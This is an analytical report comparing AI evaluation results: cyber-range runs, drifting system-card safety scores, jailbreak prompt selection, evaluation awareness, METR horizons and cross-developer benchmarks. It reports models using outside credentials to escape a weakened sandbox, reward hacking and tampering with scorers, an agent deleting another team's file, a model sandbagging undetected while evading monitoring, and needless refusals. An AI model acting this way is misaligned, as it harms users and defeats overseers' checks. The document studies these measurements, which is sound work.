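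AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Results for some older models are less certain at high token budgets, as three of them had 15 runs each at up to 10 million tokens but only five each at up to 100 million.

On shorter hacking tasks, success also rises with the token budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests of up to 50 million tokens, run alongside the security company Irregular. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI used compaction to fit these runs into a fixed context window, and says it can't tell exactly how much of the improvement came from the harness rather than the models.

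Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of the 4.6 doublings. At this rate, testing one model with 10 million tokens and an equally able one with 50 million would create a gap of about 12.5 points between their success rates.

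A matched token budget can still be too small to show a difference between two models. AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains that an agent needs more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. A low limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, where the best models would stand out. One such task, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

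AISI expresses ability as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time.

| | 2.5M tokens | 50M tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent frontier model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
| Current frontier | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |

The larger budget widens the gap between the two horizons from 80 minutes to 10 hours, but the ratio between them grows only from 3 to 3.5. Much of the widening therefore comes from multiplying both horizons by a similar factor. Newer models gain somewhat more, and AISI's estimate of the trend over the past year is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

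More tokens don't help with every kind of task. On the medical test HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work. In the hacking tests that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, the harness supplied that check by reporting whether the model had completed the task. This is realistic for hacking, because an attacker usually finds out whether a break-in worked, but a doctor using a chatbot gets no such signal.

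Large token budgets are expensive mainly because many tasks must be repeated often enough to get stable results. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, single runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

### The Zero Energy test

In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. AISI had hardened the network and had not planted a way in. Agents had to gain administrative control of the research section. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it could finish. An infrastructure fault ended its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

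Both Astra models have a perfect success rate, but GPT-6.2 Astra is cheaper and faster. Its median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

This result depended on the token budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so at least half of its successes would have counted as failures under the 50-million-token limit of AISI's earlier tests.

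AISI also listed conditions that limit what the result means:

- It had disabled the models' safeguards.
- The network had automated protection on its computers, but no people or AI systems were watching for an attack or responding to one.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they still had no login details.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike those of most organisations, and some Windows protections were off.

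The extra access most weakens the claim that the models can break into a hardened company. AISI describes the models' starting position as "assumed compromise", so the runs show what they could do once partly inside. The runs are much weaker evidence that the models could have got in from outside. The comparison with Sol is less affected, because the error was in the network's router and presumably gave all three models the same advantage.

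The result could also be an underestimate, since AISI notes that a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance might improve performance. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI presents the results as the models' minimum capabilities. That is sound for this network and starting point, but the same models might do worse on a network with active defenders. AISI plans to test the next version from starting positions outside and inside the network, which would show how much the extra access helped.

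## Comparing models released at different times

Developers usually publish a new model's scores next to those of models they released months earlier. In the meantime, the test may have gained new questions and a stricter grader, and the developer may have updated or withdrawn the older model. Retesting an unchanged model can show how much changes to the test matter, because any change in its score must come from the test conditions or from chance.

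### One model's score in successive system cards

The table shows the harmless response rates Anthropic reported for seven models across six cards. The figures are percentages measured through the API without a system prompt, presumably including those from the April card. A dash means the model isn't in that card's table.

| Model | 7 April | Opus 4.8 card | 9 June | 30 June | 24 July | 1 Sept. |
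|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 98.53 | 98.18 | 97.71 | 97.71 | — | — |
| Mythos Preview | 97.84 | 97.23 | 95.86 | 95.86 | — | — |
| Opus 4.8 | — | 97.98 | 97.46 | 97.46 | 97.46 | — |
| Fable 5 | — | — | 96.94 | 96.94 | 96.94 | 96.94 |
| Mythos 5 | — | — | 97.09 | 97.09 | 97.09 | 97.09 |
| Sonnet 5 | — | — | — | 96.65 | 96.65 | 96.67 |
| Opus 5 | — | — | — | — | 96.34 | 96.34 |

Sonnet 4.6's failure rate, the share of harmful requests it helped with, rose from 1.47% in April to 2.29% in June, although the model was presumably the same. This 56% increase amounts to 0.82 percentage points, several times the margins of error of about 0.1.

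Changes to a test can make a new model look worse than it is. Sonnet 5 scored 96.65% in its own card, 1.88 points below Sonnet 4.6's April score. In the same card, Sonnet 4.6 scored only 1.06 points higher than Sonnet 5, so 44% of the apparent decline comes from changes to the test.

The revisions seem to have raised failure rates by a similar proportion in every model. Between the April card and the Opus 4.8 card, failure rates rose by 24% for Sonnet 4.6 and 28% for Mythos Preview. By 9 June, they had risen by another 26% for both Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. These increases can be used to roughly convert older results for models that Anthropic stopped listing. Opus 4.6 failed on 0.73% of requests in April, which would correspond to about 1.1% on the June test. Adding Sonnet's increase of 0.82 percentage points instead would more than double Opus 4.6's failure rate, which is probably too harsh.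 But the pattern is based on only three models from one developer, so running Opus 4.6 again would be more reliable than converting its old result.

Mythos Preview's drop is larger partly because Anthropic averaged its results with and without thinking in April but reported only the results with thinking in June. The April rate with thinking was 97.35%, so leaving out the results without thinking accounts for 0.49 points of the 1.98-point drop. Changes to the test presumably account for the other 1.49.

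### What Anthropic changed

For the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with Opus 4.6 as the model that grades answers. The old grader tended to give extreme scores and passed some moderate violations as harmless, while the new one catches them. In multi-turn conversations, Opus 4.6 also replaced Opus 4.1 as both grader and simulated user. Opus 4.6 was more persuasive and technically detailed as a simulated user, so scores from before the change came from easier conversations.

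The questions also changed. Anthropic added a category on illegal drugs in April, and it attributes nearly all of Mythos Preview's 1.4-point deficit against Opus 4.6 to that subject. The same category could also account for Opus 4.8's entire lead over Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 scored 0.55 points higher overall and about 10 points higher on illegal drugs, which would add about 0.6 points to the overall score if the 16 policy areas count equally. On the test used before April, the two models might have looked equally safe.

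Anthropic sometimes replaces a whole set of tests. In September, it replaced its multi-turn test on influence operations, such as networks of fake accounts, with 16 new scenarios of ten conversations each. Partial help towards a harmful outcome now counts as a failure even if the model stops before completing the request. Unless the older model was also run on the new test, a newer model's lower score could mean a worse model, harder scenarios or stricter grading.

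### Scores that stay the same

An unchanged score doesn't prove that the test stayed the same. Mythos 5 has the same rate in four cards, 97.09% with a margin of 0.20 points. A new run would probably have produced a slightly different figure, so Anthropic seems to have reused the old one.

An evaluator can re-run an old model only while somebody still has access to it. In its 30 June card, Anthropic entered "n/a" for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on its revised surveillance test. It had little choice, because it had withdrawn both models in response to a US export-control directive.

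The September comparison, in which Fable 5.1 had the lowest pass rate, is uncertain because it includes carried-over scores. Fable 5.1 failed on 5.33% of requests and Mythos 5 on 2.91%. Changes to the test could explain the whole gap only if revisions since June had raised failure rates by 83%, which is more than the 56% increase from two revisions in the spring. Fable 5.1 is therefore probably worse on this test, but how much worse is uncertain.

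On claude.ai, where models run with Anthropic's system prompt, whether Fable 5.1 improved on Fable 5 depends on which card's score for Fable 5 is used. Fable 5 scored 98.51% in Anthropic's July card and 99.54% in the September card. Fable 5.1 scored 99.53%, which is 1.02 points above the July figure and 0.01 points below the September one. Fable 5's score may have changed because of a new system prompt, since Anthropic often revises these prompts.

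A similar reversal appears in the scores for conversations about suicide and self-harm. On 9 June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 responded appropriately in 54% of them, down from 70% for Mythos Preview. The evidence for a decline is weak, because Mythos Preview had itself scored 54% in the Opus 4.8 card. The margins are about 14 points either way, so chance could account for the difference, and the earlier figure also included results without thinking.

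OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with those in the GPT-6 Astra card, because its policies, graders and datasets change. The Astra card includes scores for older models, but these may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI tested at launch. Its comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol uses Sol as it was around September. This helps someone deciding whether to switch, but it may understate or overstate the progress since Sol's release.

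OpenAI also dropped two prompt-injection tests because recent models had near-perfect scores on them. This is sensible, since a test that every model passes can't distinguish between them, but readers can no longer track those scores over time.

### Prompts selected against older models

OpenAI's fixed jailbreak set, described earlier, puts its older models at a disadvantage because attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat them. An invented example shows how large this selection effect can be when the new model is no better than the old one.

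Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 attack prompts and three equally robust models: an old model, a new one from the same developer, and a competitor's. Each model has 100 weak spots, which are prompts on which it gives harmful help 80% of the time, and it always refuses the other 900. The new model shares 40% of the old model's weak spots, and the competitor's model shares 10%. The evaluator runs each prompt once on the old model and keeps the 80 that succeed.

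| Refusal rate | All 1,000 prompts | The 80 selected prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 92% | 20% |
| New model | 92% | 68% |
| Competitor's model | 92% | 92% |

The new model leads the old one by 48 points on the selected prompts, although the two are equally safe. If f is the failure rate on a weak spot and o is the share of weak spots that the two models have in common, the false lead is f(1 − o), here 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The false lead disappears only if both models have the same weak spots. The competitor does best because it shares the fewest weak spots with the old model.

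Half of OpenAI's fixed prompts came from an attacker that had not supplied training data for Astra, but the selection effect remains if that attacker also developed its prompts against older models.

OpenAI's multi-turn tests are better evidence of progress, because the attacker responds to each model and can look for that model's weak spots. Astra improved on earlier models in these tests too. But the attackers come from OpenAI's internal red-teaming, so their general strategies may still suit the older models.

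The main content-safety test has a milder form of the problem, since OpenAI built it around conversations that its existing models handled badly. OpenAI also checks that each new model resists jailbreaks that testers found in earlier periods. These checks are useful for catching old faults that return, but a developer may have fixed those specific faults, in which case a high score is weak evidence that the model will resist new attacks.

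### When a model recognises the test

Newer models more often write that they might be in a test. Apollo Research's figures, given earlier, were higher for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.5 at the same effort level. OpenAI found still more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra, according to thezvi's account of that model's system card. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

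A single awareness rate per model isn't enough to correct for this, because awareness depends on the scenario. When Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), the model showed awareness in 52% of samples in the sandbagging condition and in none of the counterfactual samples used for comparison. The two sets of samples therefore differed in awareness as well as in the incentive to do badly. If GPT-5.5 performed equally well in both, it might have had no tendency to sandbag, or it might have recognised that it was being tested.

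Anthropic has some direct evidence that a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Its researchers suppressed the internal representations linked to evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and reran their behavioural tests. According to thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model then cooperated modestly more with misuse and harmful system prompts, while results on other tests changed little. Its ordinary misuse scores may therefore make it look slightly safer than it is. A newer model that recognises more tests could benefit more from this effect, in which case part of its improvement over Opus 4.6 would not carry over to real use.

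A test of sandbox escapes allows a rough estimate of how much awareness would have to explain. A sandbox is a closed environment that confines an agent. Anthropic deliberately weakened one and ran more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security gives the share in which each model used credentials or files from outside:

| Model | Used outside credentials or files |
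|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Suppose Mythos 5.2 never escapes when it recognises a test, and otherwise escapes in 21% of scenarios, as Mythos 5.1 did. To reach its overall escape rate of 3.1%, it would have to recognise the test in 85% of scenarios, since 0.15 × 21% is about 3.1%. The required share would be higher if Mythos 5.1 had also recognised some scenarios as tests and behaved better in them.

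Opus 5.5's result makes this explanation less likely, because it did almost as well as Mythos 5.2, which voices more suspicion than other recent Claude models. Better training probably accounts for much of the improvement over Mythos 5.1, but these figures don't show how much.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested could also underestimate how often it recognises a test. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being detected. A newer model could therefore mention tests less often than its predecessor while recognising them just as often.

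The definition of awareness is also unstable, so rates from different developers or dates may describe different behaviour. OpenAI uses "metagaming" for reasoning about how a grader or monitor will treat the model's work, and "oversight gaming" for acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. A model that mentions a grader and then does the task honestly counts under the first term but not the second. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised the section of the model's card that covers this behaviour and removed a chart comparing metrics because it could confuse readers.

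A newer model's lower score isn't evidence of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, without a test that separates sandbagging from lack of ability. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on some biology tests fell slightly, and thezvi suspects that the model recognised the tests and held back. This is possible, but the outside results were mixed. Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio found both gains and losses.

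Tasks from real work may be harder to recognise as tests, because ordinary programming probably looks less suspicious than a planted temptation to break into a server. In an OpenAI simulation on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, though the models could still have detected signs of simulation.

### Leaked answers and later corrections

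A newer model's training data may also include the test questions. Anthropic lists a knowledge cutoff of May 2026 for Opus 5 and June 2026 for Fable 5.1, so anything published in June about a test could be in Fable 5.1's training data but not in Opus 5's. When a test lets models search the web, the date of the run also matters, because an unchanged model can find answers posted since its release.

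Anthropic corrected its results on BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, after an improved detection system found solutions that the benchmark's designers hadn't intended. It lowered Opus 4.6's single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73% and Sonnet 4.6's score from 74.72% to 74.01%. Opus's lead grew by about half a percentage point.

For these scores, Anthropic marked the suspect answers wrong without running the questions again. When Anthropic found 11 suspect answers from several copies of Opus 4.6 working together, it instead blocked the leaks and re-ran the questions, and the agents still got 8 of the 11 right. Their score fell by 0.24 points, whereas marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it by about 0.9. A model that uses a leak might still have solved the problem without it. BrowseComp measures ability, but the same difficulty arises in a hacking test if a model finds a published exploit.

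Configuration errors can also come to light after release. OpenAI corrected the HealthBench values in its GPT-6 Astra card 19 days after publishing it. Any comparison between the original values and those of a later model would have reflected the faulty configuration as well as the difference between models. OpenAI lists such corrections in a change log at the top of the card, but tables elsewhere that copied the original values have to be updated separately.

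### METR's time horizon

METR compares models released years apart, and tasks that were difficult for the oldest are easy for the newest, so it measures ability in human working time. METR establishes how long a skilled person needs for each task, then runs the model on all the tasks and fits a curve to its success rate as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%.

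The curve has this form, where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and b determines how quickly success falls:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

When t = h, the fraction t/h is 1 and the success rate is 50%, whatever the value of b. If a model had a horizon of 8 hours and succeeded on 90% of one-hour tasks, b would be about 1.06, and the model would succeed on 80% of tasks that take a little over 2 hours. AISI's horizons, described earlier, use this stricter 80% standard, so they can't be compared directly with METR's 50% horizons.

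A time horizon is less sensitive to a change of tasks than a plain success rate. Suppose the example test has 50 one-hour tasks and 50 eight-hour tasks, and the model succeeds on 70% overall. If the evaluator adds 50 tasks of 32 hours, on which the curve predicts 19% success, the overall rate falls to 53%. The horizon is still 8 hours because the new results lie on the same curve.

Real tasks don't fit a curve neatly, because two tasks that take a person eight hours can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. New software for running the tests can also affect performance. So when METR changed its tasks and infrastructure for version 1.1 of the measure in January 2026, it re-ran earlier models and re-estimated their horizons. This gives newer models a baseline from the same version, which is missing when a version 1.0 horizon is compared with a version 1.1 horizon.

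Estimates also depend on which runs count as successes. A model sometimes exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours with such runs counted as successes and about 6 hours without them. With the slope from the invented example, the lower estimate would reduce the expected success rate on a ten-hour task from 57% to 37%. Comparing GPT-5.4's 13-hour estimate with an older model's estimate under the stricter rule would give GPT-5.4 credit for ability it hadn't demonstrated.

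The lower figure is the better estimate of what GPT-5.4 could do without reward hacking, although it may be somewhat too low. If METR scores every reward-hacked run as a failure, it fails the model on some tasks that the model could have completed properly, as Opus 4.6 did with most of the BrowseComp questions after Anthropic blocked the leaks. The higher figure is still a warning about GPT-5.4's propensity to reward hack, because a gap this large means the model exploited the scoring often enough to distort the measurement.

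Re-running old models doesn't help when the newest one completes almost every task. Suppose the longest tasks take 16 hours and a model succeeds on 85% of them. Its 50% point then lies beyond the data, so the estimate depends on the assumed slope. With a slope (b) of 1.06, the horizon would be about 83 hours, and with a slope of 0.7, it would be about 190 hours. Only longer tasks could resolve this difference, and they are expensive to build and to time people on.

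METR's recent assessment of an early version of Mythos 5.2 came close to this limit. According to thezvi, METR judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Earlier models had solved half to three quarters of one long internal task, and the new model solved nearly all of it. Such results support ranking the new model above Fable 5.1, but they can't show how much better it is, and the next model will have almost no room to improve on that task.

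## Tests that put several developers' models side by side

An outside tester can give every model the same questions and use the same grader, whereas some system cards copy competitors' published scores. Using the same questions and grader removes some differences in how the models are tested, but reasoning settings may still vary, and a harness that suits one company's models may work poorly with another's.

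### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models. Both tested the same six models through APIs, and each relaxed some of the filters around its own models to keep them from interrupting the other's tests. The results therefore apply to the models themselves, not to ChatGPT or the Claude app.

| Models | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's main test |
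|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning on in most runs | Reasoning off |
| o3, o4-mini | Reasoning models | Reasoning models, but the harness dropped their reasoning between turns |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | No reasoning | No reasoning |

Because Claude ran in different configurations in the two halves, nobody can combine them into one ranking.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. In the main test, a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual refusals played the user and invented the situation, working from 250 starting prompts. Opus 4 also scored the results. Most conversations ran to 32 turns and some to 80. A typical transcript had about 6,000 words (roughly 8,000 tokens), which would fill 4% of a 200,000-token window, so the test provides little evidence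 about how models behave with long inputs.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful requests, such as planning an attack on a sporting event, when the system prompt encouraged it. Opus 4 resisted more, and Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3. But o3 scored high for needless refusal in about 4% of transcripts, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

VentureBeat took the exchange as a sign that reasoning helps models resist misuse. Sonnet 4 is evidence against this, since it was as cautious as o3 even with thinking turned off. The evidence on o4-mini is unclear. Bowman and colleagues call it at least as well aligned as the Claude models in their summary, but in their detailed findings they group it with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as worse on many measures, including misuse.

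Anthropic had built the harness for Claude, and it passed tool calls as plain text instead of using OpenAI's own mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool errors in about 6% of transcripts, often by announcing a tool call and ending the turn without making it. Anthropic also had to leave out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because its own tools didn't support the interface o3-pro needs. o3 did well on misuse despite the unfamiliar harness, which makes that result more credible.

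The harness matters more in Anthropic's sabotage test, where a model carries out an ordinary task and a harmful side task while another model watches for the harmful one. Claude succeeded at sabotage much more often than OpenAI's models. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to how capable each model was in a harness that discarded its reasoning between turns. The blackmail rates for o3 (9%) and o4-mini (1%) aren't comparable with the other models' rates either, because Anthropic had to modify the scenario for those two.

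In the other half of the exchange, one jailbreak test by OpenAI (2025) put each of 60 forbidden questions into about 20 disguises, such as a translation or a shift to the past tense. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but after reading many of the answers, OpenAI concluded that grader errors explained most of the gap. The grader passed blunt refusals but often failed softer ones, and it made this mistake more often with Claude. In one case, it failed Opus 4 for giving lawful selection criteria to a landlord who wanted help hiding discrimination against tenants.

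The scoring rule magnified such errors because it counts only the most harmful tenth of the attempts, about 120 out of 1,200. If a model resisted every attack but the grader mistook 12 of its answers for completely harmful, its average over all attempts would be 99%, while the reported score could fall to 90%.

Claude did better than o3 when user messages conflicted with the system prompt, but the choice of prompts probably helped it. Human testers had developed those conversations against particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI replayed them unchanged to Claude. OpenAI's later jailbreak set has the same selection effect.

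The clearest evidence about reasoning comes from running Claude with reasoning on and off. To test for scheming, OpenAI ran 13 scenarios 100 times each, checking whether agents broke promises or lied about their work. Opus 4 schemed more with reasoning on. Claude also did better with reasoning off when it acted as a maths tutor and users tried to talk it into giving away answers. Differences between the two companies' models can't explain either result. OpenAI still concluded that reasoning models tended to do best across the exercise, but it based that largely on comparisons between different models.

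Both companies warned against precise comparisons. OpenAI wrote that it was not aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", and Bowman and colleagues prioritized broad impressions. Each company also knew its own models better than the other's and had more access to them. The finding that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were weaker against misuse holds despite these problems, because both companies reached it using different prompts, harnesses and graders.

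### Refusing to answer or guessing

OpenAI also asked the models factual questions with web search turned off. The Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions and so gave few false answers. In a test about real people, o3 and o4-mini refused almost ten times less often. o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also more false ones. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o3 and both Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers.

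An invented example shows why that last result matters. Two models answer 100 questions, and each is right on 40% of those it attempts.

| | Refused | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 12 | 18 |
| Model B | 10 | 36 | 54 |

A gives a third as many right answers as B and a third as many wrong ones. If a wrong answer does k times as much harm as a right answer does good, A scores 12 − 18k and B scores 36 − 54k. A scores higher when k is above 2/3, but both scores are then negative, and a model that refused every question would beat both with a score of zero. Refusing some questions is worthwhile only if the model refuses the ones it would get wrong.

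OpenAI took Claude's refusals as a sign that the models are aware of their uncertainty. But a model that mainly refuses questions it can't answer should be more accurate on the ones it does answer, and Claude was no more accurate than o3 on those. Either Claude knew less, or its refusals didn't closely match the gaps in its knowledge. Some refusals were unrelated to uncertainty, such as when Sonnet 4 declined on privacy grounds to name the venue of a YouTuber's wedding.

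With web search on, all the models do extremely well on these questions, so the trade-off matters for products without search and much less for ordinary chatbots.

### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026. The tracker compares models from many developers on 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, which here includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to reach a goal. Each agent goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of every variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

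| Model | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. If this is a 95% interval, its width is about what 140 independent runs would give. If the best Gemini 4 model was measured with similar precision, the 3.9-point gap between it and Opus 5.5 would have a standard error of about 2.8 points, so it could be due to chance. The gap of about 60 points between the top and bottom of the table is too large for chance to explain. The table is also a poor basis for judging whole companies, since Google's Gemini 4 models did far better than its Gemini 3.8 Flash.

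Neither Faisal nor TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports the models' reasoning effort. This setting could matter a great deal, since changing it alone shifted GPT-5.6 Sol's rate by 59 points in the software-repair experiment by Sun, Kwon and colleagues. That shift is nearly as large as the full range in Gray Swan's table, although the task was different.

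Effort settings could also affect comparisons within one model family. If Gray Swan ran the models at their defaults, Opus 5 ran at high effort and Opus 5.5 at medium, so part of the improvement from 14.1% to 4.1% may come from the lower setting. Fable 5.2's result would then be more impressive than Opus 5.5's, because Fable 5.2 had the same 4.1% rate at high effort.

TechRadar quotes Gray Swan's advice to aim for a cheating rate "very close to 0%", on the grounds that agents get many opportunities to cheat each day. An agent with 50 opportunities a day would cheat about twice a day at a rate of 4.1%, and once every two and a half days at 0.8%. These figures are not forecasts, because real opportunities may be less tempting than those in a test.

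The models rank differently on prompt injection. iAfrica reports that, within 15 attacks, attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon least often (2.3%), followed by Gemini 4 Carbon (2.5%), with Anthropic's models close behind. They compromised Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL most often (94.3%). Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

These rates cover up to 15 attacks. If the attacks were independent, Argon would fail about 0.16% of the time on each one and Nemotron about 17%. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate of 0.21% on OpenAI's single queries is about an eleventh of Argon's 2.3%, but over 15 independent queries it would rise to about 3.1%, slightly worse than Argon's. Even then, the two models can't be ranked, because they faced different attacks.

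In an earlier Gray Swan contest, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models over three weeks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable, with 8.5% of attacks succeeding, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. Google has probably improved its models a good deal since then, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the earlier contest used a different rule for success, counting an attack only if the agent also hid the harmful action from the user.

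Open-weight models were generally more vulnerable to manipulation. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, told reporters that a company that hosts such a model itself needs it to behave reasonably by default. Closed models may have developer's filters behind their API, which a self-hosted model lacks. If the closed models were tested with these filters, part of their lead comes from the filters. This is more likely for prompt injection, which a filter can detect, than for reward hacking.

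Gray Swan funds its public evaluations itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It publishes the full data for each model and environment, so outsiders can recompute the rates. Gray Swan developed 12 benchmarks with Nvidia, which Fakti.bg counts among the 17 and Faisal describes as additions still to come. The partnership evidently didn't keep Nvidia's own model from coming last on prompt injection.

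### Seven models under one protocol

Academic researchers have less reason to favour a particular developer. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers five models that handle text and images, and two image generators. The researchers used standard safety benchmarks, known jailbreak attacks, prompts in 18 languages, and a test of compliance with rules such as the EU AI Act. The table gives the text results, with higher scores meaning safer.

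| Model | Standard benchmarks | Jailbreak attacks | 18 languages | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.59% | 54.26% | 77.50% | 90.22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.06% | 41.17% | 67.00% | 73.54% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82.09% | 31.43% | 51.75% | 64.58% |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.19% | 33.42% | 64.00% | 77.11% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.60% | 46.39% | 45.97% | 45.97% |

GPT-5.2 has the highest score in every column, by at least 7.8 points in all but the first. The other models' order varies by test. Grok 4.1 Fast came second on jailbreak attacks, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, although Ma and colleagues write that it came last or nearly last on everything.

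Grok's reported score for the 18 languages is probably a copying error. It is identical to Grok's compliance score and would put Grok last, but Ma and colleagues rank Doubao last of the five models on that test. Grok's true score should therefore be above 51.75%.

A rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. It is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation is only 0.3 between the standard benchmarks and the jailbreak attacks, and 0.7 between the standard benchmarks and compliance. Five models are too few for a reliable estimate. When the prompts include images, by contrast, the five models rank in the same order on the benchmarks and the attacks.

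The image results also show that the two columns have different scales. GPT-5.2 scored 97.24% under attack and 92.14% on the ordinary benchmarks, although attacks are supposed to make a test harder. The difference between the two scores is therefore a bad measure of how much attacks reduce a model's safety.

A shared protocol gives every model the same prompts and attacks, but it makes reasoning comparable only if it also sets how much effort the models use. The choice of models is also uneven, since xAI's is a "Fast" model and Google's is a "Pro" model.

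### When another model gives the answer

Outside testers can also score a mixture of models without noticing. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it screened every prompt for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI engineering. In Anthropic's own apps, including Claude Code, the older Opus 4.8 answered the flagged prompts, and only a separate log entry recorded the switch. Through the API, flagged prompts were refused unless the tester had turned on this fallback.

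*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how testers differed in scoring Fable 5 when Opus 4.8 answered in its place. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, counted Opus 4.8's answers as Fable 5's. Vals AI, another testing company, published one set of scores that included those answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Agents' Last Exam separated out the tasks that Fable 5 had done alone.

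| Test | Including Opus 4.8's answers | Alternative score |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92%, with refusals as failures |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56%, with refusals as failures |
| Agents' Last Exam | 22.0% | 22.8%, on tasks Fable 5 did alone |

On GPQA Diamond, the scoring rule moved Fable 5 from 2nd place to 94th. Opus 4.8, an older model, correctly answered the questions that make up the 37.6-point difference, which were about 40% of the correct answers in Fable 5's higher score. The rule barely affected the overall Vals Index, presumably because few of its tasks were about the flagged subjects.

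Including answers from the older model, Opus 4.8, in Fable 5's score also narrows the measured gap between the two models. Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable 5 on about 8% of tasks and that the combined score was 64.9, about 2.2 points above Opus 4.8 alone. If those replaced tasks were typical of the rest, Fable 5's lead on the tasks it did itself would be about 2.4 points.

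The figures for Agents' Last Exam aren't quite consistent. The evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. Its pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 stepped in and 22.8% on the rest, which gives the overall rate of 22.0% only if Opus 4.8 stepped in on about 15% of tasks. The 35% may measure something other than the share of tasks where Opus 4.8 stepped in.

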